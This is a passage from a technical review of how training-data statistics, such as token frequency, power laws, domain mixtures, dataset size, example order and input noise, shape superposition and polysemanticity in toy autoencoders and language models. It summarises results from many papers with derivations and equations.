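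The evidence from real language models is correlational. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied about 16,000 units of a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It grouped the units first by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch of text, then by the similarity of their directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance, and units for code and mathematics formed one region. The agreement holds for coarse groups, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined nine units that represent colours, days and temperatures, and found that those that belonged together could be identified by their joint activity but not by the similarity of their directions. Errors in the sparse autoencoders could affect both results.

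The bag-of-words experiments use tied weights, so the same vector writes a feature into the layer and reads it out. Most real networks can use different vectors for the two. According to Shi and colleagues, this considerably changes how much error overlap causes. For five independent features with a variance of 1 arranged in a pentagon, the total squared error is 7.5 with a tied linear readout and 3 with the best separate one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vectors that write and read a feature can even be almost orthogonal, and that different features can have almost the same writing vector and remain readable. Such cases disappear if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. Without that restriction, the angles between feature directions do not determine how much the features interfere.

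Prieto and colleagues leave untied autoencoders to future work and have no complete mathematical account of when constructive interference gives way to filtering. A single layer also cannot show how later layers change the geometry. In Gemma, for instance, "May" starts out away from the other months because it is also a verb. If the prompt makes the meaning clear, the months form a rounder circle over successive layers. Word counts alone do not predict that change. A direct test would train a language model on text with altered co-occurrences and check whether its circles and clusters move, but these studies changed the training statistics only for autoencoders and word embeddings.

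## Common and rare features in a corpus

In a corpus of real text, a few features are very common and most are far rarer. In the toy autoencoders, a feature that became rarer than its neighbours could lose its direction. Frequency therefore affects which features a layer stores, how much capacity each gets and how early the network learns it. The evidence comes mostly from toy models, and the measurements in real language models are correlational.

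### Power laws and domain proportions

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, known as Zipf's law. If $i$ is a word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, its probability is approximately

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words with $\alpha = 1$, the most common word makes up about 9 per cent of the text and the top hundred make up 45 per cent, while the rarest appears once in about 570,000 words. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, counted tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. They used four ways of splitting text into tokens on four text collections, and the exponent was always close to 1. Nobody has a complete list of the more abstract features in text, so theories usually assume that their frequencies follow a power law too.

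These frequencies are partly a choice. Developers assemble a training corpus from domains such as web pages, books and computer code, and they decide what share each domain gets. If domain $k$ has share $h_k$, and feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i^{(k)}$ within it, the feature's overall frequency is

$$p_i = \sum_k h_k\, p_i^{(k)} .$$

Doubling the share of code in a corpus doubles the frequency of a feature that occurs only in code, but hardly changes the frequency of a feature that is equally common everywhere.

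In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) build a theory of domain proportions on this difference. They assume that domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar, and differ in their rare, specialised ones. Within each domain, skill frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha > 1$. A network has room for a limited number of skills and learns the most common ones in each domain $k$, up to a cutoff rank $x_k$, so learning more specialised skills from one domain leaves less room for those from others. If two domains have the same exponent, errors that raise the loss equally and no skills in common, the loss is lowest when $x_k \propto h_k^{1/\alpha}$, where $h_k$ is the domain's share of the training data. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the network then learns about 2.5 times as many skills from a domain with four times the share of another.

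The full theory also accounts for how many examples of each skill the network sees, and it predicted the losses of language models trained on different data mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did. But it treats each skill as either learned or not and doesn't model overlapping directions, whereas a network in superposition can also store a rare feature badly.

### How loss depends on width

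Liu and colleagues used the ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy experiments to study features whose frequencies follow a power law. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, independently of the others, and its active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input. Most of the networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and a set of larger networks had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions.

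Liu and colleagues varied superposition by changing the optimiser while keeping the data the same. With enough ordinary weight decay, the network stores roughly as many features as it has dimensions, mostly the common ones, which they call weak superposition. In what they call strong superposition, a modified update pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, and the network stores all the features with overlap.

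In the ideal case of weak superposition, the network stores the $m$ most common features perfectly and drops the rest. The loss is then the total contribution of the dropped features, which for $\alpha > 1$ and many more features than dimensions is

$$L = \tfrac43\sum_{i>m} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-(\alpha-1)} ,$$

where $4/3$ is the average square of an active feature's value. At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent. The trained networks matched this calculation closely. When the frequencies did not follow a power law, neither did the loss.

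In strong superposition no features are missing, and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps between $d$ directions of length one add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$, as noted earlier. Dividing by the $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average,

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)} \approx \frac1m \qquad (d \gg m).$$

The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so if the directions are spread evenly, the loss should fall as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. In the larger networks, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law with $\alpha = 1.2$, and 0.89 for frequencies that fell linearly. The frequency distribution, which determines the exponent in weak superposition, has little effect on it here.

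It does matter when the distribution is steep. At most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can all overlap by the same small amount, so only about $m^2/2$ features can be well separated from one another. In the trained networks the most common features took these places, and the rarer ones overlapped much more. If errors on the crowded features dominate and do not shrink with width, the loss is proportional to

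$$\sum_{i>m^2/2} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-2(\alpha-1)} .$$

The measured width exponent was close to the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, and the second is larger when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. At $\alpha = 1.8$, doubling the width cuts the loss to about a third.

It is hard to explain why the larger exponent applies. When a loss is the sum of two shrinking terms, the one that shrinks more slowly normally dominates in the end, which would give the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that with a steep distribution, training concentrates on the most common features, leaving mainly errors on the rare ones, but they present the rule as an observation and do not derive it. When they repeated the experiment with networks wide enough to separate all 1,000 features, the exponent still rose for steep distributions, though to less than $2(\alpha-1)$. A division into well-separated and crowded features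 cannot explain this result. They think it more likely that a feature's share of the space shrinks gradually as the feature becomes rarer.

### The same exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the $1/m$ law in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from its row in the output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for each possible next token. There are many more tokens than dimensions, but every row had a length clearly above zero, so they classed the models as being in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$.

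They also measured the models' losses on four text collections and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\gamma}} + L_0 ,$$

with the same $C$ and $\gamma$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant covers errors that greater width cannot remove, such as the inherent unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent was $\gamma = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. For Chinchilla, an earlier series of language models from DeepMind, they inferred $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from published results. Token frequencies have an exponent near 1, for which the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1 in strong superposition and no power law at all in weak superposition.

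The agreement suggests that interference causes the loss to fall, but does not show it. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements concern the output matrix and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so depth could account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the losses due to width and depth should be similar if developers balance the two well. Another mechanism could also produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a theory in which loss is inversely proportional to width because many parts of the network do the same job and their errors average out, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

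The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so a randomly initialised output matrix would pass the same test. No experiment changed the token frequencies, so the results cannot show that a steeper distribution would change a language model's exponent as it does the toy model's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

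### How much room common features get

In these toy models the optimiser forced the network to store every feature. In a follow-up with ordinary training, Guo and colleagues let the network drop features. Their autoencoder had 10,000 features with power-law frequencies and an average of ten active at once. Below a critical width, it mostly stored the common features and dropped the rare ones. As the width grew, it added features roughly in order of frequency until it stored them all. The more uneven the frequencies, the wider the layer had to be to store everything, because the rarest features then contribute so little to the loss that storing them seldom lowers it enough to offset the interference they cause.

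Even so, more uneven frequencies lowered the total loss. Guo and colleagues explain this by letting the features' shares of the space vary. They measure a stored feature's share by a score $h_i$ that is never smaller than its feature dimensionality, and show that in a wide layer with many more stored features than dimensions

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \big(\hat w_i\cdot \hat w_j\big)^2 \approx \frac{1}{h_i},$$

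where $\hat w_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one. A feature with twice the share therefore has half the total squared overlap and receives about half as much interference. Giving more room to common features reduces the errors that occur most often. Ganguli and Simoncelli's efficient-coding theory likewise assigns more neurons to common stimuli.

The calculation is accurate only for slightly uneven frequencies. In one of the main examples, the exponent is 0.2, which makes the most common of the 10,000 features about six times as frequent as the rarest. With an exponent of 1, as with word frequencies, the most common feature would be 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

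The length of a feature's direction is a poor guide to how well a network stores that feature. In Guo and colleagues' networks, common features had slightly shorter directions than rare ones. Common features receive less interference, so they need a less negative bias to filter it out and less extra length to make up for that bias. In Liu and colleagues' networks, which were trained with the modified update and often on steeper distributions, the most common features had the longest directions.

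Word frequency also affects what kind of decoder can recover a feature. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 800 dimensions on bags of words from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough to recover them. Another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition and needed a non-linear decoder. The remaining 5,405 presumably did not meet the recovery threshold with either kind of decoder.

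A simple calculation shows why frequency would divide the words in this way. Suppose a readout gives 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, plus independent interference with a variance of 0.01. The best linear estimate then has

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + 0.01}.$$

A linear probe has an R² of 0.94 for a word in 20 per cent of samples, but only 0.17 for a word in 0.2 per cent. The interference is the same in both cases, but the rare word's presence varies so little that interference accounts for most of the variance in the signal. A non-linear decoder with a cutoff at 0.5 can still recover the rare word almost perfectly, because the interference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Linear probes may therefore underestimate how well a network stores its rare features.

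The exact numbers depend on the threshold of 0.5, which is lenient because a word could pass with half its variance unexplained. The words also differed in more than frequency. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. These two groups differ in their correlations as well as their frequencies.

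### The order in which features are learned

Frequency also affects how fast a network learns a feature, because rare features appear in fewer training examples. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how superposition changes this. The inputs have 1,024 independent features. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and an average of one feature is active per input. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed teacher, which multiplies feature $i$ by $i^{-\beta}$ so that rarer features are also less important.

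Without superposition, the student has as many dimensions as there are features and learns one multiplier $s_i$ for each. Starting from zero, the multiplier follows

$$s_i(t) = i^{-\beta}\big(1-e^{-r_i t}\big), \qquad r_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps times the learning rate. The learning rate of each feature, $r_i$, is proportional to its frequency, so the student learns common features first. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the thousandth feature takes about 2,000 times as long as the first. By time $t$ the student has learned features up to a rank proportional to $t^{1/\alpha}$, and the loss comes from those it has not yet reached:

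$$L(t) \;\propto \sum_{i > t^{1/\alpha}} i^{-(\alpha+2\beta)} \;\propto\; t^{-(\alpha+2\beta-1)/\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$ the exponent is only 0.09. Measured exponents agreed with the formula.

To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into fewer dimensions with a fixed random matrix $W$. The student learned a smaller matrix $B$ between compression and readout:

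$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top B W x + b).$$

For students with 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, the loss fell approximately as $1/t$ in the middle of training for all tested values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$, this exponent is more than ten times the exponent without superposition. The errors on individual features also fell together. Each dimension of the compressed code mixes common and rare features, so an update that helps with one feature affects many others. At $t = 1{,}000$, a student without superposition had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest, while a student with superposition was learning all 1,024 in parallel.

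The compressed student's faster progress is temporary, because its loss eventually stops falling, while the full-width student's loss can approach zero. The speed-up also depends on how important rare features are. According to the formula, the full-width student's exponent reaches 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, the largest value tested, and would exceed 1 at higher values, where rare features matter even less. Superposition might then bring no speed-up.

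Only the compressed student has a ReLU and a bias, so the comparison changes more than the amount of overlap. Chen and colleagues found that the exponent of 1 appears only when both the ReLU and the bias are present, and they cannot yet explain why it takes that value. An exponent near 1 does not by itself indicate superposition, because their theory gives about the same value without superposition when frequencies fall exponentially with rank.

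The main obstacle to applying this result to language models is that the experiment takes its feature directions from a random matrix, while language models learn theirs. The matrix gives every feature, however rare, a full-length direction from the start. Parallel learning may not carry over to networks that learn their directions, because training can leave the directions of rare features unfinished, as it did in the replication of the toy autoencoders.

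### Pretraining counts in real language models

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025) directly compared frequencies in a training corpus with a language model's representations. They studied 24 factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map plus a constant that approximates how the model gets from the subject ("France") to the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden vector and recorded how often the edit made the model output the object of a different example. A high success rate means one map works across the whole relation.

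The researchers counted how often subjects and objects appeared in the same training sequence for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two models with public training data, searching about two trillion tokens. The average count for a relation correlated with the success rate at $r = 0.82$, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Success rates averaged above 90 per cent once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 4,000 times for OLMo-1B and 2,000 times for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In the OLMo models, this threshold did not depend on how far training had progressed, so exposure seems to matter more than the model's general ability at that point.

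A model can recall a rare fact without such a map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when given a few examples, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

These results fit the toy models, in which common features are easier to read linearly, but Merullo and colleagues did not measure superposition. A linear map between two hidden vectors does not show how much the directions involved overlap with others. The data are also observational. Relations that people write about often may be simpler or more regular, and the researchers note that linear representations of common concepts might just be easier to find. A controlled test would involve training models on corpora that differ only in how often chosen facts appear.

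A similar experiment could vary domain proportions, which is practical because developers already train many models on different mixtures. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), research on these mixtures measures validation loss and performance on downstream tasks. No published study appears to have varied the mixture and measured superposition. Such a study could, for example, raise the share of code and check whether features specific to code gain room in the model's representation and become easier to read linearly, while features common to all domains change little.

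## How much data there is and in what order it comes

Most of the toy experiments so far used unlimited data. They generated new examples at each training step, so the networks were trained on every feature in countless combinations. Real datasets are finite, and the amount of data can determine whether a small network stores features or individual training examples. There is much less evidence on the effect of data order, and much of it comes from experiments that varied the starting weights rather than the data.

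### Storing examples instead of features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy autoencoder on a fixed set of $T$ examples. They used $d = 10{,}000$ equally important features, each active with probability $p = 0.001$, so an example had about ten active features. Most experiments used only $m = 2$ hidden dimensions. They rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorising easier, and updated the weights 50,000 times, each on the whole training set.

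When $T$ is small, the hidden vectors of the training examples, $h_i = WX_i$, lie at the corners of a regular polygon with $T$ corners, while the feature directions form no recognisable shape. Henighan and colleagues measure this by applying the dimensionality formula to the hidden vectors instead of the feature directions. In the polygon, each example has $2/T$ of a dimension.

The statistics of a small sample explain why. Only about 1 per cent of pairs of examples share an active feature, so in a set of a few dozen, most features occur in one example or in none. In such a set, the ten features of an example always occur together, and features of different examples almost never do. The earlier results on correlation suggest that features should merge when they always occur together and can overlap without harm when they never do. Each example thus behaves like a single feature that never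 appears alongside another.

A short calculation shows how two dimensions can hold many examples. Suppose no two examples share an active feature. Let $W = \sum_i h_i X_i^\top$, and give each feature a bias of $-c$ times its value in the one example that contains it. For example $i$ as input, the output is then the sum of all the examples $X_j$, each multiplied by $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j\cdot h_i - c)$. This factor has to be 1 for $j=i$ and 0 for every other example. If the hidden vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, that requires $r^2 - c = 1$ and $r^2\cos(2\pi/T) \le c$, which together give

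$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)} .$$

The radius must be at least 1.2 for 5 examples, 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100. With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could hold any number of such examples, but the weights would have to keep growing. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked around $T = 30$ and later fell sharply.

Henighan and colleagues suggest that a language model could memorise passages of text similarly. Using a separate neuron for each passage would be very wasteful, but passages that never occur together can share neurons without interfering. They present this as a hypothesis, and they tested only toy models.

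### The transition to features

With enough data, the same network learns features. It arranges five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Each of the five has a dimensionality clearly below $2/5$, the value for a perfect pentagon, probably because the small contributions of the other 9,995 add up. For dataset sizes in between, neither the features nor the examples form a clear pattern.

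In the original experiments, the models stopped arranging training examples in a polygon at about $T = 700$ and began representing features instead at about $T = 5{,}000$. Adam Jermyn repeated the work in a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes, but with boundaries at about 100 and 20,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference.

As data is added, the loss on new examples rises to a peak between the two regimes and then falls. This is a form of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as the data or the network grows. The peak was small in the original experiments, with a test loss of about 1.01 in the middle regime. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, because every example has length 1. Even networks that have learned the pentagon stay close to 1, since five features account for only about 0.05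 per cent of a typical example's squared length. In Jermyn's replication, however, the peak reached 5,000. Memorising many examples requires large weights, which can produce large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

The peak also appears in networks with more than two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied the network's width $m$ and the dataset size $T$ together, and found regions where increasing either one increased the test loss. In networks with four dimensions, longer training made the peak higher, and raising weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed it. Marius Hobbhahn, another commenter, still found double descent with fewer and less sparse features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

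Jermyn also investigated how much data a network needs before it switches from memorisation to learning features. Networks trained at very different sparsities switched at about the same value of $Tp$, the expected number of times a feature occurs, which was roughly ten. The agreement was weaker in wider layers. This result fits the hypothesis that a network has to see each feature several times in different combinations. Stronger weight decay had no visible effect on the switch, although it should have brought it forward if memorisation fails once weight decay prevents the weights from growing.

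Rarity in these models therefore makes sharing dimensions less harmful but increases the amount of data needed to learn the features. If the same rule holds when frequencies are unequal, a single corpus could contain enough data to learn its common features but not its rare ones. These experiments did not test that, because they gave all features the same frequency.

### Repeated examples

Repeating examples can make a network memorise them even when the dataset is large enough for it to learn features. Jermyn trained networks on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared several times. Two or three copies made no difference, but with five copies, the repeated example replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. When Jermyn repeated more than five different examples, the network memorised five of them and learned none of the features.

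A rough comparison of the benefits explains this. A given feature occurs in about $Tp$ examples, so learning it corrects about $Tp$ values. An example contains about $dp$ active features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times corrects about $Rdp$ values. Memorising is worth more when

$$R\,dp > Tp, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R > \frac{T}{d}.$$

The probability $p$ cancels because when features are rarer, the repeated example also has fewer active features. For larger datasets, the measured boundary was close to $R = 0.4\,T/d$, so ten times as many examples should require about ten times as many copies for memorisation. Smaller datasets required more copies than the formula predicts.

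Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, looked for memorised examples in a network trained on real images, the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units. Real examples share many features, so Olah used a more forgiving measure, which searches for the direction $v$ that best singles out an example:

$$D^{*}(i) = \max_{v}\; \frac{\langle v, h_i\rangle^2}{\sum_{j}\langle v, h_j\rangle^2}.$$

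A score near 1 means that some direction responds to this example and hardly any other. Most digits had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly written. The network may have memorised them, though Olah calls the result far from conclusive. The toy results also warrant some caution, because the team had to tune the training settings carefully to get clean polygons.

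### What an effect of order would look like

A curriculum presents training examples in a deliberate order, such as easy before hard or one domain after another, to try to control the order in which a network learns. Learning follows an order even when the data are shuffled. Chen and colleagues showed that networks without superposition learn common features before rare ones.

The order of the training data could change a network's final representation in two ways. Training might end before the network has adjusted to the later data, in which case more training on a mixture of all the data would remove the difference. Or the loss might have several minima, with the early data determining which one the network reaches, and then more training would not remove the difference.

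For the second case, the toy autoencoder predicts that sparse data at the start should lead to opposite pairs of features, which cause errors once the data become denser. If the pairs survive, the network will end up with more overlap than one trained on the same examples in random order. Starting with dense data should instead give the most important features their own dimensions and leave the others out. If that arrangement survives, the network will store fewer features than it could. Nobody appears to have published a clean test of these predictions, which would start several copies of a network from the same weights, train them on the same examples in different orders, and then train all of them on shuffled data until the loss stops falling.

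The closest experiment comes from Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They trained small classifiers on a sequence of synthetic tasks, each with its own set of known features, and mixed in some stored examples from earlier tasks. To find a feature's direction $w_i$, they presented the feature alone and recorded the hidden vector. They then measured its overlap with the others as

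$$S_i = \sum_{j\neq i} (w_j\cdot \hat w_i)^2 .$$

The overlap dropped sharply when a new task began, recovered, and then exceeded its earlier level. Sparser features overlapped more, as in other toy models. Features with short vectors and high overlap lost the most strength during later training, while those with long vectors were fairly stable despite overlapping.

These results show that staged data can disturb a representation, but not that staging increases superposition. Every new task adds features to the same space, so overlap would probably rise whatever the order of the tasks. $S_i$ also grows when the other features' vectors get longer, even if the angles stay the same. Training a comparison network on the same tasks in shuffled order would have distinguished between these possibilities, but Wasilewski and colleagues did not do this.

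Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, derive one way in which early directions can persist. In their model, an output $\hat y = v^\top Wf$ reads features from the hidden layer through a vector $v$. When the network trains on a later task with correct outputs $y$, the average change in feature $i$'s direction is

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)\,f_i\big]\,v ,$$

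where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the feature never occurs in the later data, $f_i$ is always zero and its direction does not move. Weight decay can still shrink it. Features that do occur in later tasks but are no longer useful have less protection. In simulations with five consecutive tasks, such features lost strength and overlapped more with others, especially in deeper networks.

They also trained a Vision Transformer, a transformer that processes images, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, two at a time. To follow features between stages, they used a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of units for several networks. Accuracy on earlier classes fell as training continued. In the penultimate layer, the vectors of the most important features became shorter, but their overlap changed little. Two earlier layers gained capacity instead. In this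 small case study, staged data affected the strength of features more than their overlap. Features overlapped more in a variant where the network had to choose among all classes. Both results depend on the crosscoder's estimate of the features, and neither has a shuffled control.

Elhage and colleagues left open the question of how to control superposition. Devkar (2024), in *Superposition through Active Learning lens*, tried to reduce it by choosing the order of training images, with mixed results. Devkar trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, on batches of the images it was least confident about until it had used the whole dataset. Compared with ordinary training, the average cosine similarity between representations rose from 0.885 to 0.927 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.310 to 0.254 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Devkar concludes that this order increased superposition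 on both datasets, partly because the classes formed less distinct clusters. But poorly separated classes can have many causes, and similarity between representations does not measure overlap between features. The two training procedures also differed in more than the order of the images.

### Curricula in larger models

Studies of language models use much larger datasets but do not measure superposition. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They kept the text samples fixed and sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same broad training phases under every ordering, and the ordering mainly changed how long each phase lasted.

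Elgaar and Amiri also examined the output matrix, where Liu and colleagues had measured the overlap between token directions. In models with up to 160 million parameters trained on data in random order, the spread of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, changed sharply late in training. Elgaar and Amiri interpret this change as a sign that the matrix is running out of capacity. Curricula that ordered the data from easy to hard reduced the change, and the differences narrowed in larger models. Reversing the verb-variety curriculum lost much of the gain in accuracy, so the direction of the order mattered. However, sorting also changed when the model saw each domain. For example, the word-frequency curriculum placed more computer code near the beginning. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of easy-to-hard order from that of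 a changing mixture of domains, and they provide little evidence about features inside the model.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of order from the effect of data choice more carefully. For each of three curricula, the researchers took the data a model had seen up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The shuffled data worked better than random samples of the full dataset, and the same data in curriculum order worked better still. Order can therefore improve performance, but better performance doesn't necessarily mean more or less superposition.

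*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) links order to representation more directly. Its networks learned to compute both an easy feature, which a linear readout could recover from the input, and a harder, non-linear one. After ordinary training, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the hidden activations. When the network fully learned the hard feature before being taught the easy one, the gap was smaller, though still present, after it had learned both.

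A later discussion, *Representation biases* (2025), suggests that a gap remains because a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which may spread the feature's variance over more directions. The experiment measured how much of the activity each feature accounts for, so it doesn't show whether the first feature learned also gets a more exclusive direction.

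### Incidental polysemanticity

The clearest demonstration that early conditions can fix a representation comes from random starting weights. Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied an autoencoder with $d$ features and at least as many hidden neurons $m$. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx)$ without biases, and a penalty on the hidden activations encourages it to use few neurons. The loss is

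$$L = \sum_i \Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\lVert W_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The three terms penalise directions whose length differs from 1, positive overlap, and the use of many neurons.

The penalty produces a competition between neurons. If we ignore overlap and absorb constant factors, the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$ follows

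$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)|W_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

The first term is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for all nonzero weights. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow and the others shrink. As the largest weights grow, $\lVert W_i\rVert$ approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight remains. This takes time of order $1/\lambda$. The neuron that happened to start with the largest weight is the most likely to keep a nonzero weight.

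Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. With $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, the expected number of these collisions is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m} \approx \frac{d^2}{2m} .$$

When two features share a neuron, their weights on it have the same sign about half the time. The features then interfere, and at least one of them usually loses its weight on that neuron. In the other half of cases, the signs are opposite, so the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes it. Without interference, the neuron ends up representing both features. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $d^2/(4m)$.

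Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The trained networks followed the predicted trend, and the factor of $1/4$ was fairly accurate. In this model, one neuron per feature is far from enough to prevent polysemanticity. The expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when $m$ exceeds $d^2/4$, which is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features.

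Each feature in such a pair has a dimensionality of $1/2$, as in an antipodal pair that forms because there are too few dimensions for the features. Here there are enough dimensions, and Shi and colleagues point out that one cannot tell the two situations apart from a list of what neurons respond to.

The result also depends on the data, because no two features ever occur together in this experiment and so sharing a neuron never causes an error. In the discussion of the report, one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough to coincide. Lecomte and colleagues found this plausible but expected most unrelated features to coincide only rarely in practice. The original experiment does not vary how often features coincide. A later version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise inside the network can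 also produce incidental polysemanticity.

### Whether early arrangements last

The same model shows why a network can get stuck. Suppose two features occupy opposite directions on one neuron while another neuron is unused. Rotating one feature towards the unused neuron by an angle $\varphi$ keeps the reconstruction perfect, but the feature's penalty becomes $\lambda(\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi)$. This rises from $\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$ at 45 degrees, then falls back to $\lambda$ once the feature has its own neuron. The shared and separate arrangements have the same loss, but there is a barrier between them, and gradient descent does not push the network over it.

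Lecomte and colleagues propose taking a neuron that represents several features, splitting it into two copies with halved outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing to train. The copies might then specialise in different features. If this worked, it would show that some polysemanticity results from the course of training rather than from having too few neurons.

Training also gets stuck in other toy models. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, it often reached the worse of two arrangements, so Shi and colleagues note that their phase diagrams show where training ended up, not necessarily the best solutions. Henighan and colleagues occasionally found training examples arranged on two circles of different sizes that failed to merge into one. This happened mostly in very narrow layers, and results were much more consistent with more than three dimensions. Some networks trained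 with noise also keep their sparse codes after the noise is removed.

Other arrangements disappear with more training. For example, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* traced apparent superposition to too little training, and it vanished when the networks trained for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500. Networks can also lose a solution during training. In Jermyn's experiments, some networks trained on 10,000 distinct examples briefly learned features and then lost them, and some memorised a repeated example and later forgot it.

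Each stage of a curriculum starts from the weights the previous stage ended with, so a curriculum could exploit the cases in which networks get stuck. But Lecomte and colleagues varied neither the data nor their order, and the feature pairs in their networks persist because they never cause errors on the training data. In a sparse-to-dense curriculum, paired features would eventually occur together and cause errors. Whether the pairs would then separate is still untested.

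## Random noise and adversarial changes to the inputs

Engineers can change the training inputs by adding random noise or an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change chosen to make the network's error as large as possible. The evidence on noise comes mostly from networks with a single hidden layer, and the evidence on adversarial training comes from toy autoencoders and image classifiers.

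### Why input noise keeps neurons off

Noise during training can lead a network to a sparse code, as mentioned earlier. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, worked out why. They trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer to reconstruct a clean image $x$ from a noisy version $x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every input dimension. Neuron $j$ has input weights $u_j$, a bias $b_j$ and output weights $v_j$. Without noise, the network computes

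$$z_j = u_j\cdot x + b_j, \qquad y = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) + c .$$

An older approximation, valid for weak noise, treats the noise as a penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. When Bricken and colleagues trained networks with that penalty instead of noise, the networks did not become sparse. They therefore analyzed how the noise passes through the ReLU without using the approximation.

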